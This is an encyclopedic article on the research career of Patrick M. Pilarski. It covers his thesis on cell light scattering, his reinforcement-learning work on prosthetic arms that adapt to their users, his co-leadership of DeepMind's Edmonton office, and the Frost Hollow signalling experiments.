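# Patrick M. Pilarski: research career at the University of Alberta, Amii and DeepMind Alberta

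## Education, doctoral research and academic posts

Patrick M. Pilarski is a Canadian engineer and machine-learning researcher at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, where he is a professor of medicine. He is best known for his work on artificial arms that keep learning from the people who wear them. He holds a research chair at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), one of Canada's three national AI institutes. From 2017 to 2023, he co-led the Edmonton office of the AI company DeepMind.

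Pilarski trained as an electrical engineer, with a bachelor's degree (B.ASc.) from the University of British Columbia in 2004 and a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from the University of Alberta in 2009. He then did postdoctoral work in Alberta's computing science department with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. He finished in 2014 and took up a faculty post in medicine that April. Most of these dates come from the biography on his own website, *Patrick M. Pilarski*. The University of Alberta's directory entry, *Patrick Pilarski*, has the same text, so the two pages count as one source, Pilarski himself. The doctorate is better documented because the thesis is public.

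### The doctoral thesis

Pilarski worked on his thesis, *Computational Analysis of Wide-Angle Light Scattering from Single Cells* (2009), from September 2004 to August 2009 under the supervision of Christopher Backhouse. Engineers at Alberta were then developing a miniature wide-angle cytometer, an instrument that shines a laser through a single cell and records the scattered light on a camera chip. Light that leaves the cell sideways forms bright blobs, and Pilarski wanted to infer the arrangement of the cell's interior from them.

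The medical interest lies in mitochondria, the small bodies that supply a cell with energy. They account for roughly 90% of the visible light that human cells scatter to the side. In earlier studies of cultured cancer cells, mitochondria clustered around the nucleus were associated with sensitivity to chemotherapy, and mitochondria near the cell's outer edge with possible resistance. An instrument that could distinguish these arrangements without dyes might provide a cheap, fast test.

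Calculating the pattern from a known cell is ordinary physics, but the reverse calculation, called the inverse scattering problem, has no general formula for a biological cell. The light wave arriving at each point of the camera has a strength and a phase, which is its position in the wave's cycle. With both, a standard mathematical operation called the inverse Fourier transform would in principle give the positions of the scatterers. But the camera records only brightness, so the phase is lost, and different arrangements of scatterers can produce almost the same picture. The same cell can also produce two very different pictures when rotated, so comparing images pixel by pixel doesn't help much.

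Pilarski therefore worked mostly on the weaker question of what *kind* of arrangement a cell has. (In a later chapter he makes a first attempt at recovering positions, by repeatedly adjusting a guessed structure until its pattern resembles the target.) Learning to recognise kinds of arrangement requires a large set of labelled examples, which nobody had. Few wide-angle cytometers existed, and the most realistic simulation method could take days or weeks on a computing cluster.

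His way around this was a fast simulator, mtPatterns. It treats each mitochondrion as a point that radiates equally in all directions, much as X-ray crystallographers treat electrons, and it ignores light that bounces from one mitochondrion to another. For each point $s'$ on the detector, the program adds up one wave per mitochondrion:

$$A(s') = \sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{-2\pi i\,(|s'-r_n| + d_n)}, \qquad I(s') = |A(s')|^2$$

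Here $r_n$ is the position of the $n$-th mitochondrion, $d_n$ is the distance the laser light travels to reach it, and $I$ is the brightness, with all distances in wavelengths. Waves make a bright blob where they arrive in step and cancel where they don't. Each image took between a fraction of a second and a minute on a laptop.

The shortcut might be inaccurate because many mammalian mitochondria measure 400 to 800 nanometres across, close to the laser's wavelength of 632 nanometres, and objects of that size may scatter light unevenly. Pilarski found that uneven scattering barely changed the pattern within the cone of about 30 degrees that the detector covers. He also compared the simulator with real cells from a human lymphoma line. The average gap between neighbouring blobs was 5.51 degrees in the simulation, against 5.12 and 6.04 degrees in two real cells, with a spread of about 1.5 degrees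 in each image. These figures agree fairly well, but the comparison covers only one statistic and two cells.

Pilarski used the simulator in Chapter 5. He built 1,455 model cells, each containing between 83 and 677 mitochondria in one of four arrangements: tight clumps, a layer around the nucleus, an even spread, or a layer near the outer wall. He generated an image of each cell and reduced it to 21 numbers that describe its texture, such as how much of the image consists of spots, edges or ripples. He then trained six standard learning algorithms to identify the arrangement from those numbers, using nine tenths of the data for training and the remaining tenth for testing, and repeated this until every tenth had served as the test.

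The best accuracy was 99.7%, from a multilayer perceptron (a small neural network) that used seven of the 21 numbers. A simple rule based on a single number, the amount of fine spotting, reached 98.7%, because the pattern becomes finer and busier as the mitochondria spread more widely. The neural network therefore added only one percentage point. Accuracy fell sharply when the algorithms had to separate narrower from wider versions of the same arrangement.

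More importantly, all the cells were simulated, and the same program produced the training and test images. Pilarski expected the trends to hold for patient samples, but the 99.7% figure is not evidence that they do, and it is not a diagnostic accuracy.

Pilarski also filed two patent applications with colleagues during his doctorate, both still pending when he submitted his thesis. One, filed in December 2007 with Backhouse and X.T. Su, covers methods of cellular image analysis. The other, filed in September 2007 with six named inventors, covers a chip and software for automating FISH, a chromosome test in which fluorescent probes light up chosen stretches of DNA. Pilarski had adapted his image-analysis methods to read FISH images for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

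### From cell images to reinforcement learning

Pilarski changed fields quickly. According to his list of *Selected Talks*, he presented image analysis for medical chips to Alberta's AI seminar in September 2009. By April 2010 he was speaking at a reinforcement-learning workshop in Barbados, and by that November his subject was adaptive prostheses. The Barbados talk was about feature selection, which means deciding which few measurements of a complicated signal to keep. He had spent much of chapter 5 on the same problem.

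Pilarski continued to apply machine learning to messy biological signals in his work on powered arms, but he needed a different kind of learning. His cell classifiers learned only once, from a file of labelled examples. A powered arm receives a continuous stream of signals from a person who tires and changes habits, and nobody can label each moment with the right answer.

In myoelectric control, electrodes on the skin pick up the small changes in electrical potential that a contracting muscle produces, and a controller turns them into commands for the motors of an artificial limb. A strong signal from the biceps might close the hand, for example, and one from the triceps might open it. Pilarski explained the principle to the Edmonton magazine *Edify* at 30, while he was a postdoctoral fellow.

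In reinforcement learning, a machine learning system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward is a single number that the system receives moment by moment, and it does not show what the correct action would have been. In the arrangement Pilarski described to *Edify*, the amputee supplies the number by pressing a button, positive when the limb does well and negative when it does badly.

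"Over time" has a precise meaning here. Reinforcement-learning systems usually maximise a discounted total, in which each further step into the future counts for less by a factor $\gamma$ (gamma) between 0 and 1. A general value function, or GVF, keeps this arithmetic but replaces the reward with any signal at all, such as a joint angle or a muscle signal. It is a learned prediction of that signal's discounted future total, under a given way of behaving:

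$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,C_{t+1} + \gamma C_{t+2} + \gamma^2 C_{t+3} + \dots \mid S_t = s,\ \pi\,\right]$$

where $C$ is the signal, $s$ is the present situation and $\pi$ is the way of behaving.

Suppose the signal is the strength of a muscle contraction, $\gamma$ is 0.5, and the next readings will be 0, 2 and 4, followed by zeros. The correct prediction now is $0 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 4 = 2$. One step later, the correct prediction is $2 + 0.5 \times 4 = 4$. The first prediction equals the next reading plus $\gamma$ times the second prediction: $0 + 0.5 \times 4 = 2$.

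This link lets a GVF learn while the arm is in use. Suppose the system had predicted 1.5 instead of 2. One step later, it gets a reading of 0 and makes a new prediction of 4, which together imply 2. The earlier prediction was 0.5 too low, so the system raises it by some fraction of that error. It can do this at every step, without labelled examples or waiting for all the future readings. The new prediction may also be wrong, but the errors tend to shrink with experience. A larger $\gamma$ extends the prediction further ahead, to roughly two steps at 0.5 and ten at 0.9.

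A GVF makes predictions but does not choose actions. A controller can use these predictions, for instance to prepare the joint that the wearer is about to need. In his biography, Pilarski writes that he pioneered the use of GVFs to adapt myoelectric controls in real time, and that his work includes some of the first published methods for letting users train a prosthetic arm by reinforcement learning. The university's directory repeats both claims without adding evidence.

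### University posts, research chairs and Amii

Pilarski's primary appointment is in the Department of Medicine, in the Division of Physical Medicine and Rehabilitation, the specialty that helps people regain function after amputation or injury. He is also an adjunct professor in Computing Science. He taught graduate courses on reinforcement learning in 2015 and 2017, and four of the six doctoral graduates he lists took their degrees in computing science. He has held adjunct posts in the Faculty of Rehabilitation Medicine since April 2014 and in Biomedical Engineering since May 2024. He has been a research affiliate of Edmonton's Glenrose Rehabilitation Hospital since January 2015, and with Jacqueline Hebert he leads the university's BLINC Lab, which works on bionic limbs.

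Pilarski's appointment began in April 2014. His website lists that start date with the title "Professor", but he reached that rank later. Amii called him an associate professor in October 2020, as did its profile *Patrick M. Pilarski*, which was online in November 2024. By May 2026 the University of Alberta listed him as a full professor.

He has held two research chairs, the first a Canada Research Chair in Machine Intelligence for Rehabilitation. The federal government funds these chairs to help universities attract and keep strong researchers. According to the University of Calgary, a Tier 1 chair goes to an established world leader for seven years and brings the university $200,000 a year, while a Tier 2 chair goes to an emerging researcher for five years and brings $100,000 a year.

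CIFAR's profile, *Patrick M. Pilarski*, dates his chair to 2016. Amii described the chair as current in October 2020 and as past by November 2024, so it must have ended between those dates. If it was a Tier 2 chair, which would fit someone two years into a first faculty post, a single term would have ended in about 2021. This is a guess based on the programme's rules, as his biography gives neither the tier nor the end date.

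Pilarski's current chair is a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, to which he was appointed in 2021. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, appoints these chairs under the national AI strategy, and each holder works through one of three national institutes, in his case Amii. Amii welcomed 15 new chairs in January 2021. It is less clear whether his term was renewed. CIFAR's French-language profile still listed only the 2021 term in November 2025, but Amii's profile, *Patrick M. Pilarski*, named him as a chair holder in July 2026.

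Pilarski is both a fellow and a director of Amii, a national AI institute run as a not-for-profit corporation. As a fellow, he is one of the institute's affiliated researchers and keeps his university job. As a director, he helps govern it. He has sat on the board since 2017, and for about six years of that time he also co-led a company's research office in the same city. From 2014 to 2016, when Amii was still part of the university, he served on its management advisory board. He completed a training programme for corporate directors in 2024 and also sits on the board of Silvacom Holdings.

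In July 2026 Amii still listed Pilarski as a fellow, chair holder, board member and professor of medicine. In May 2026, however, his University of Alberta directory entry carried a notice that he was accepting no new students, staff or trainees "for the foreseeable future", so his research group may be getting smaller.

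## Experiments with artificial arms that learn from their users

A powered artificial arm usually has more joints than its wearer has muscles to control them. People who lose an arm above the elbow need a replacement elbow, wrist and hand, but may have only the biceps and triceps left to control them. The mismatch is greater with higher amputations, because the prosthesis has to replace more joints and fewer muscles remain.

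The usual workaround is to control one joint at a time. Two muscles move the joint back and forth, and a separate signal, such as tensing both muscles together, switches to the next joint on a fixed list. Edwards (2016), in *Adaptive and Autonomous Switching*, gives the example of drinking a cup of coffee. The wearer switches to the hand, opens it, closes it around the cup, switches to the elbow, bends it to drink and straightens it, then switches back to the hand to let go. Some commercial arms offer more than 20 grips and joint movements, so clinicians often cut the list down to a few. The list then stays the same even when the wearer's muscles, habits or tasks change.

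Pilarski has tried letting an artificial arm adapt during use, either by training it with the wearer's approval and disapproval or by having it predict the wearer's next movement.

### The 2011 actor-critic study

In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Pilarski, Dawson, Sutton and colleagues trained a simulated arm using a person's key presses. Their algorithm has two parts that learn together. The critic estimates $V(s)$, the discounted sum of future reward from the current situation $s$. The actor chooses how fast to turn each joint.

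The situation consisted of four numbers: the elbow angle, the wrist angle, and two muscle signals (biceps minus triceps, and wrist flexors minus wrist extensors). The software translated these into about 4.6 million yes-or-no features, of which exactly 101 were "on" at any moment. Similar situations share many of these features, so a lesson learned in one carries over to its neighbours. The algorithm then repeated four steps for every 5 milliseconds of muscle signal:

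1. The actor draws a speed for each joint at random from a bell curve. It has learned the curve's mean and spread for the present situation, and the randomness lets it try new movements.
2. The arm moves, and the system receives a reward $r$ and observes the new situation $s'$.
3. The critic calculates its prediction error, $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$.
4. The error corrects both parts. If it is positive, things went better than expected, so the critic raises $V(s)$ and the actor shifts its mean towards the speed it has just tried. If it is negative, both move the other way.

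This is the same error that trains a GVF, with reward as the signal. Suppose the critic expects a total of 2 both before and after a movement, and the user presses the approval key, worth +0.5. The study used $\gamma = 0.99$, so

$$\delta = 0.5 + 0.99 \times 2 - 2 = 0.48$$

The critic corrects a tenth of the error, which raises $V(s)$ from 2 to 2.048. Suppose also that the actor's mean speed for the elbow was 100, in the motor's own units, and that it happened to try 140. The actor then moves its mean by a hundredth of the error times the difference of 40, to about 100.19. If the user had pressed the disapproval key instead, the error would have been −0.52 and the mean would have dropped to about 99.79. This example leaves out the credit that the real algorithm also gives to the steps just before. The algorithm makes 200 of these small corrections for every second of muscle signal.

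The muscle signals came from one able-bodied person, who wore electrodes on the left arm and reached out, relaxed or pulled back at ten-second intervals. The team made two recordings of about five minutes each on different days, one for training and one for testing. The simulated arm had to match each of the three activities with the correct elbow and wrist angles.

The team first ran 750,000 time steps with an automatic reward of +1 when both joints were within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the target and −0.5 otherwise. Then a person gave the rewards instead. The screen showed the arm with the target position laid over it, and the user could press a key to give +0.5 or −0.5, with a reward of 0 if they pressed nothing. This training ran for 300,000 time steps and took less than ten minutes of user interaction. To make the task easier, the user trained the wrist and elbow separately before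 combining them.

With both kinds of reward, the joints stayed on target for most of the evaluation period, including on the recording not used in training. The human-trained arm sometimes settled at a steady position slightly above or below the target. Pilarski and colleagues attributed this to the trainer having to judge by eye when a position was good enough.

The experiment showed that a few minutes of approval and disapproval can be enough to train two joints. But it had a single subject, who was able-bodied, so it didn't show how well the method copes with the muscles of different people, let alone people with amputations. The simulation also used recorded muscle signals, so the subject never reacted to what the arm did. A real wearer would change their contractions in response, which might help the learning or disrupt it. They would also have to control the arm and grade it at the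 same time, and according to the paper, prolonged inconsistent grading could spoil a good controller.

In *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2016) had a person wearing a muscle-sensing armband control one elbow joint of a small humanoid robot, real or simulated, while grading the robot by key press. The results suggested that adding human feedback could help, but Mathewson and Pilarski called the report preliminary and noted that doing both tasks at once may demand a lot of attention.

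### Predicting the wearer's next movement

Predictions avoid the grading problem because the arm's sensors soon show whether a prediction was right. In *Towards Prediction-Based Prosthetic Control* (2012), Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues tested GVFs with able-bodied participants and with a 20-year-old man who had lost his left arm above the elbow in a work accident 16 months earlier. Surgeons had since rerouted the nerves of his missing limb to remaining muscle and skin, an operation called targeted reinnervation. He controlled a tabletop robot arm in the conventional way, while a small motor pressed on his upper arm to convey how hard the robot was gripping.

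The system made accurate predictions after training on 16 minutes of data. After three passes through the training data, its predictions of grip force rose two to three seconds before the force itself. In an able-bodied trial, it could anticipate muscle signals by half a second to two seconds after about ten minutes of learning. These predictions didn't control anything, so the study could not show that they made the arm easier to use.

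That year, in *Dynamic Switching and Real-time Machine Learning for Improved Human Control*, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues applied the same idea to the switching list. One able-bodied person used a robot arm with four movable joints to carry five balls over a barrier, in ten trials of about two minutes each. Four GVFs, one per joint, predicted how much each joint would move over the next few seconds. Whenever a movement ended, the system ranked the joints by these predictions, so that the joint most likely to move next came first on the list.

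The right joint came first in 70% of 386 switches, a 23% improvement on a fixed order that an expert had designed for the task. The estimated time per switch fell from 1.57 seconds to 1.32. The best possible fixed order would have taken 1.55 seconds per switch, and the saving over that order was about 7% of the experiment's total time.

But the participant had used only the fixed list. The team calculated the savings afterwards from the recordings, assuming that switching through a changing list would be as quick as through a fixed one. That is doubtful, since people can memorise a fixed list but have to check a changing one.

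Ann Edwards, a master's student of Pilarski and Hebert, tested adaptive switching in live use. In the simpler of two experiments, one person with an above-elbow amputation and one able-bodied person repeated a routine of opening and closing the robot's hand, swinging the arm across and waving the wrist. A synthetic voice named the active joint after each switch. Each participant did three trials of three minutes each with the fixed list and three with the adaptive one. The adaptive list saved about 20 seconds per trial, or 11% of the time. The routine was very predictable, and Edwards points out that a programmer could have written suitable lists by hand, but the learning system found them without any prior information about the user or the task.

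In the second experiment, three able-bodied people did the ball task with a more capable robot arm. One had experience with muscle-controlled arms and two were novices. The figures are averages over three trials, each with five rounds of the task.

| Participant | Switches, fixed list | Switches, adaptive list | Minutes spent switching, fixed list | Minutes spent switching, adaptive list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
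| Experienced user | 463 | 337 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| First novice | 528 | 359 | 11.0 | 9.8 |
| Second novice | 503 | 369 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Everyone made between a quarter and a third fewer switches, but the novices saved little time. One participant reported pausing after each switch to check whether the arm had chosen correctly, a delay that the 2012 calculation had left out. *Application of real-time machine learning to myoelectric prosthesis control* (Edwards, Dawson and colleagues, 2016), the journal version, reports a significant drop in switching time for both tasks. In the harder task, that result depends heavily on the experienced user, because one novice saved no time and the other's saving was smaller than the variation between trials. Edwards expected the novices to catch up with practice, and by the fifth and final round all three participants were faster with the adaptive list.

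Edwards also developed autonomous switching, in which the arm switches joints by itself when it predicts that the user is about to do so. The arm could learn this behaviour and unlearn it when the task changed. Users switched manually less often, but the predictions still needed to be more accurate. Giving users feedback improved performance considerably.

Pilarski's BLINC Lab overview of this work, *AI Applied to Transforming the Science and Art of Prosthetic Restoration*, describes the two switching methods as "arguably the first" continual learning methods studied while someone with an amputation used them. The claim is plausible, but only one person with an amputation took part in the adaptive-switching experiment, controlling a robot arm fixed to a table for nine minutes of trials.

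### The BLINC Lab's people and devices

The lab combines Pilarski's machine learning with clinical work led by Hebert, a physician. Pilarski summed up the lab's approach in *BLINC Lab's Work with Amii* (Ayotte, 2022) by saying that people usually expect to learn how to use a tool, but "the tool should also learn about the person".

Gautham Vasan was one of several graduate students who worked on different parts of that idea. In his 2017 and 2018 studies, participants with and without amputations taught an artificial arm to coordinate its joints by demonstrating the desired movement with an intact arm. A demonstration gives the learner much more information than a key press, because it shows the desired position as well as whether the attempt was good. The method requires an intact arm, so it would not help someone who has lost both.

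The BLINC Lab overview also credits Parker with work on feedback that the limb learns to give its user, and Brenneis with automatic coordination between joints. Travnik developed a compact way to represent sensor signals for devices with little computing power. Other groups have since used it in animal experiments that restored standing and walking through electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. The lab worked closely with Sutton's reinforcement-learning group, and Sherstan's 2015 master's thesis on intelligent prostheses acknowledges support from both.

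Heather Williams worked on the limb position effect, in which the same intended movement produces different muscle signals when the arm hangs down than when it reaches up. A controller that works at a table may therefore fail at a high shelf. Williams used recurrent convolutional networks, which are neural networks that detect patterns across several signals and over time. The aim was a controller that could handle changes of position without relearning after each one, which is closer to conventional pattern recognition than to Pilarski's continual learning. Williams's thesis also includes most of a review of machine learning for prosthetic arms, written with Ahmed Shehata, Hebert and Pilarski.

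Much of the hardware came from Michael Dawson, an engineer and Pilarski's co-author from the 2011 study onwards. Dawson and colleagues first built a tabletop robot to prepare new amputees for powered arms, and Pilarski used it in the 2012 experiments. Its successor, the Bento Arm, can rotate at the upper arm, bend at the elbow, rotate and bend at the wrist, and grip. Researchers can fix it to a table or mount it on a socket for a person to wear. According to the Smart Network Centre's *5 DOF Bento Arm*, the arm combines standard motors with parts that ordinary 3D printers can make, and its maximum grip is 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a one-litre bottle of water. The lab's open-source community, BLINCdev, publishes the design files for the Bento Arm, a hand, a smaller arm, a virtual arm and the control software.

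Hebert's side of the lab also developed Gaze and Movement Analysis (GaMA), which uses people's eye and body movements to assess how well they perform with a prosthesis and how much attention it requires. This is useful for adaptive switching, because a novice may make fewer switches but spend longer checking them. In its overview, the lab calls GaMA the new "gold-standard" and says that others have used it for regulatory approvals and that it led to a spin-off company.

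### The 2024 Cybathlon and the case for other approaches

The Cybathlon is an international competition, founded by the Swiss university ETH Zurich, in which people with disabilities use assistive devices for everyday tasks. The BLINC Lab first entered in October 2024, and CYBATHLON's *Arm Prosthesis Race* lists the lab's team as BLINCdev. The competitor, or "pilot", was Chris Neilson, who has an arm amputation. According to Urban Affairs' *Edmonton's Bionic Man*, the Bento Arm he wore weighed 600 grams, compared with 2.5 kilograms for his usual prosthesis. Amii announced two days before the event that the team would compete from a hub in Vancouver, but CTV News later reported in *U of A lab showcases innovations in prosthetic technologies* that the team competed in Switzerland.

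Pilarski's team came eighth, McMaster (2025) reported in *DoM's Dr. Patrick Pilarski and team places 8th in the world*. *HANDSON Hand* (2025), the winning team's account, reports that pilots had eight minutes to complete ten tasks, such as hanging up laundry, stacking cups and identifying objects in a bag by touch, and that 12 of the 18 registered teams completed at least one. Those 12 averaged 50 points out of 100, and only six beat the average, so Pilarski's team scored 50 or less.

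It is unclear what continual learning contributed to this result. Before the race, Pilarski told Amii that the device could adapt to its user over time. Afterwards, he told Urban Affairs that Neilson could show the machine the patterns he wanted. The second description also fits conventional pattern recognition, in which the wearer records examples of the muscle signals for each intended movement and the software learns, usually once, to tell them apart.

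The winning arm relied little on learning from its wearer. Stretch sensors on the pilot's shoulder opened and closed a two-fingered gripper, and a pair of commercial muscle electrodes rotated the wrist. The arm used machine learning only for the bag task, where a camera recognised the objects. The team had designed the gripper to exert more than 80 newtons, eight times the Bento Arm's listed maximum, though the lab may have modified the Bento Arm for the race. The pilot trained for many hours before the final. The 2016 and 2020 winners had used body-powered arms without motors, and *HANDSON Hand* attributes their success to the arms' reliability, light weight and simple control.

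This supports the view that better signals, stronger hardware and practice currently help a wearer more than continual learning does. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to the BLINC Lab. The winning pilot had lost her arm below the elbow and needed only a hand and wrist, while Neilson's prosthesis also had an elbow to control. And an arm that adapts has little advantage in an eight-minute race whose tasks were announced years in advance.

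Surgery competes less with learning systems, because targeted reinnervation gives a controller more signals, and the man in the 2012 prediction study had the operation and used a learning system as well. Conventional pattern recognition competes more directly, because it too can spare the wearer from stepping through a list, and commercial versions are already available. But Resnik, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of EMG pattern recognition for upper limb prosthesis control*, noted that researchers had reported on the technique for decades but had rarely examined its clinical benefits.

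Pilarski and Edwards compared adaptive switching with a fixed list, so their results don't show whether it would also work better than pattern recognition. The main advantage of adaptive switching should appear over months of daily wear, as a person's muscles and habits change and a controller calibrated once becomes less accurate. The switching experiments were far too short to test this.

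## Co-leading DeepMind's Edmonton office, 2017 to 2023

For about five and a half years, Pilarski combined his university work with a job at DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. DeepMind was best known for AlphaGo, a program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Several people behind AlphaGo had trained in Edmonton. According to Bloomberg's *DeepMind Goes to Alberta For First International Lab*, they included Aja Huang, Marc Lanctot and David Silver, who led the team and whose doctorate Sutton had helped supervise.

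Sutton met two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, at a conference in 2010, before the company existed, and became their first adviser. By 2017, about a dozen University of Alberta graduates worked at DeepMind, and the company was helping to fund doctoral students in the university's machine-learning lab.

Early that year, Sutton was discussing closer ties to industry with Pilarski and Michael Bowling, a computing scientist known for poker-playing programs. Sutton told Hemmadi (2025), in *What rose from the ashes of DeepMind Alberta*, that they already had a world-class research centre and wondered why they shouldn't try "some world-class company building". Instead, they joined DeepMind, which announced on 5 July 2017 that the three professors would lead its first research office outside the United Kingdom, in Edmonton.

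The office opened with ten people: the three leaders, six co-authors of DeepStack, and Adam White, who was returning to Canada. DeepStack is a program from Bowling's group that plays no-limit Texas hold'em at a professional level. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski kept their professorships and went on teaching and supervising students. The university paid them as part-time professors, and DeepMind also paid them a salary.

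Technology companies were then hiring so many professors that universities feared they would have nobody left to train students. Yoshua Bengio, a neural-network pioneer in Montreal, shared that worry but told Bloomberg he was more supportive of arrangements like Edmonton's, because the professors kept teaching. Alberta's dean of science, Jonathan Schaeffer, expected the office to help the university recruit. He estimated that fewer than five of his 75 graduate students had stayed in the city.

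### Pilarski's role and his research group

Pilarski was the only one of the three leaders from outside computing science. Amii's *UAlberta Expertise Brings DeepMind Lab to Edmonton* (2017) calls all three computing science professors, but its notes on the researchers correctly list him as an assistant professor of medicine.

In his University of Alberta biography, *Patrick Pilarski, PhD, BASc, ICD.D*, Pilarski writes that he "co-founded" the office and was its co-lead and a Senior Staff Research Scientist until 2023. Amii's profile gives the same titles but describes him as one of three researchers who brought the office to Edmonton. The two descriptions are compatible if "co-founded" means starting a branch of an existing company. Amii's wording is more exact because DeepMind owned the office and decided to open and close it. Neither description presents him as the senior figure. Bloomberg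 reported that Sutton would head the lab, and DeepMind's announcement named Sutton first, "together with" the other two.

The office grew to 27 people. Hemmadi describes one set of researchers working under Sutton on the fundamentals of reinforcement learning and another under Bowling on programs that could master more kinds of games, but doesn't mention a group under Pilarski. Pilarski's work in this period included *Learned human-agent decision-making, communication and joint action in a virtual reality environment* (2019), in which he and colleagues including Andrew Butcher and Michael Bradley Johanson had one person forage in virtual reality while a learning program gave audio cues.

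By 2022 he was working with a larger team. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) has ten authors. Eight were at DeepMind in Edmonton: Pilarski, Butcher, Johanson, Elnaz Davoodi, Dylan Brenneis, Leslie Acker, Joseph Modayil and Adam White. Matthew Botvinick worked at DeepMind in London, and Adam Parker at the university and Amii. Brenneis and Parker had also worked on prostheses in the BLINC Lab. The paper is about a closely related problem, how a machine that is still learning can pass useful predictions to a partner.

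### The Frost Hollow task

The player is in a forest clearing in winter and gathers heat by standing in a sunbeam at the centre. A full load of heat earns one point. Every so often a cold wind blows through, and a player caught in it loses all their heat. The trees at the edge give shelter, but they are several steps away, so the player has to set off before the wind starts. Nothing in the clearing shows that the wind is coming, and the player can only judge from the time since the last gust.

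The player's partner, which Pilarski and colleagues call the co-agent, cannot move and observes only whether the wind is blowing. It learns a GVF from this observation and sends the player an on-or-off signal when the GVF's prediction crosses a fixed threshold.

Pilarski and colleagues named this arrangement Pavlovian signalling, after the physiologist Ivan Pavlov. His dogs learned to predict food from the sound of a bell, but salivating in response to that prediction was an unlearned reflex. The co-agent likewise learns only the prediction, and its designers fix the response. The signal has a definite meaning for the co-agent, but the player may have to learn from experience how it is useful. Edwards and Parker had already used vibrations in this way to convey an artificial arm's predictions to its user. The Frost Hollow team wanted to find out how the choice of prediction and threshold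 affects the partner.

They tried two kinds of prediction. In the "accumulation" version, the predicted signal $C$ is 1 while the wind blows and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$, so the prediction rises as the wind approaches. Suppose the wind blows for two steps in every ten. When the next gust is $n$ steps away, the correct prediction is

$$v(n) = 0.9^{\,n-1} \times \frac{1 + 0.9}{1 - 0.9^{10}}$$

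The numerator counts the two windy steps of the next gust, and the denominator adds all the later gusts. The result is 1.91 when the wind is five steps away and 2.13 when it is four. The team set the threshold at 2.05, so a co-agent that has learned the cycle gives four steps' warning, and shelter is three steps from the sunbeam.

The "countdown" version predicts the number of steps left before the wind, and the co-agent signals when the prediction is three or fewer. The predictions start at zero, so an untrained co-agent signals danger constantly and takes about 100 steps to learn when the player is safe.

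Either prediction requires some sense of time. The team gave the co-agent one of several simple clocks, modelled on theories of how animal brains keep time:

- An **even clock** (the "bit cascade") restarts when the wind stops and then moves to a new position at every step.
- A **stretching clock** (the "tile-coded trace") also restarts after each gust, but it stays longer in each position as time passes. It therefore measures time coarsely just before the next gust.
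- An **oscillator** runs through a cycle of fixed length and ignores the wind.
- A **bias unit** never changes, so it gives no information about time at all.

### Results with a machine player

In the simulated version, the clearing was a row of seven positions. The player was a standard reinforcement-learning program that observed its position, its heat, the wind and the co-agent's signal, but had no built-in knowledge of what the signal meant. The pair played 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, and the team repeated each combination 30 times. The interval between gusts was fixed, random, or drifting by up to a step after each gust.

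The co-agent learned quickly, and with a fixed interval its predictions settled within about 500 steps. Players without a co-agent earned nothing in the main version of the task, while those with one earned points consistently under all three wind patterns, with a few exceptions. For example, the oscillator worked only when the interval was fixed and matched its own cycle.

The lone player's total failure is unsurprising, because the program had no memory or clock of its own and was almost guaranteed to need help. Pilarski and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could build the sense of time into the player instead. They kept the player and the sense of time separate partly because some partners, especially humans, can't be redesigned.

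The amount of heat needed for a point also mattered. The player gathered half a unit per step, and the main task required six units. Eight calm steps yielded only four units, so the player had to carry heat through a gust and shelter from it. When the team lowered the requirement to four, the player could succeed by standing still in the sunbeam. A perfectly accurate warning then made the player's results worse, apparently because the player had to learn to ignore it.

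More surprisingly, the bias unit sometimes did about as well as the real clocks, even though it only tracked the recent past and forecast nothing. If it learned fast enough, its prediction rose during each gust and fell afterwards, crossing the threshold at useful times. With slower learning, the same co-agent helped its partner earn about 30 points per episode when the interval was fixed and almost none when it varied. A prediction's accuracy is therefore different from its usefulness, as Alex Kearney, Anna Koop and Pilarski had argued in earlier work.

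### Results with a human player

In the human version, the player wore a virtual-reality headset and walked between sunbeam and shelter in a physical space of three metres by two, holding a controller in each hand. The left controller vibrated while the wind blew, and the right one when the co-agent signalled. Filling the heat gauge took nearly 27 seconds, but the calm periods lasted only 12 to 22 seconds. Birdsong and background wind made counting harder.

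The only participant was one of the paper's authors, a 40-year-old man. Pandemic restrictions had prevented the team from recruiting anyone else. He played 90 five-minute trials over ten sessions, with the even clock, the stretching clock or no co-agent. The co-agent started learning from scratch each time. To limit bias, his colleagues hid the order of the trials from him and analysed the data without him.

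The co-agents changed how he played but did not significantly change his score under any wind pattern. When the interval was fixed, he spent less time in the wind with either co-agent than with none. When it was random, only the stretching clock reduced his time in the wind. When the interval varied, he also gathered less heat with the stretching clock than with the even one, so he seems to have played more cautiously for about the same number of points.

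He came to trust the stretching clock sooner. He needed at least 0.89 seconds to walk out of the wind, not counting his reaction time. When gusts came at a fixed interval, the stretching clock reliably gave that much warning after the second gust, and the even clock only after the sixth or seventh. The stretching clock stays in the same position for much of the time around a gust, so the co-agent can correct that part of its prediction many times in a row. The even clock has more positions to correct, and although it eventually becomes more accurate, a five-minute trial contains only about a dozen gusts.

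He nearly always waited for the signal with the stretching clock, but often left before it with the even one. In his notes he described "gradually stopping counting" as he came to rely on the cues. He also sometimes risked staying in the sunbeam after a warning so he could finish filling the gauge. This earned him a point 14 times, 13 of them with the stretching clock.

Early usefulness may therefore matter more to a human partner than eventual accuracy. The machine players, however, did as well or better with the even clock. But there are other explanations. The stretching clock gave longer warnings, which left more time for gambles. A lower threshold would probably have made the even clock useful sooner. The player also understood both learning methods in detail, which an ordinary user would not.

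Pilarski and colleagues conclude that Pavlovian signalling improves the timing decisions of both human and machine partners. The evidence for machines is fairly strong, at least in this small task. The evidence for humans is limited to one expert, who was caught in the wind less often under some conditions but scored no better.

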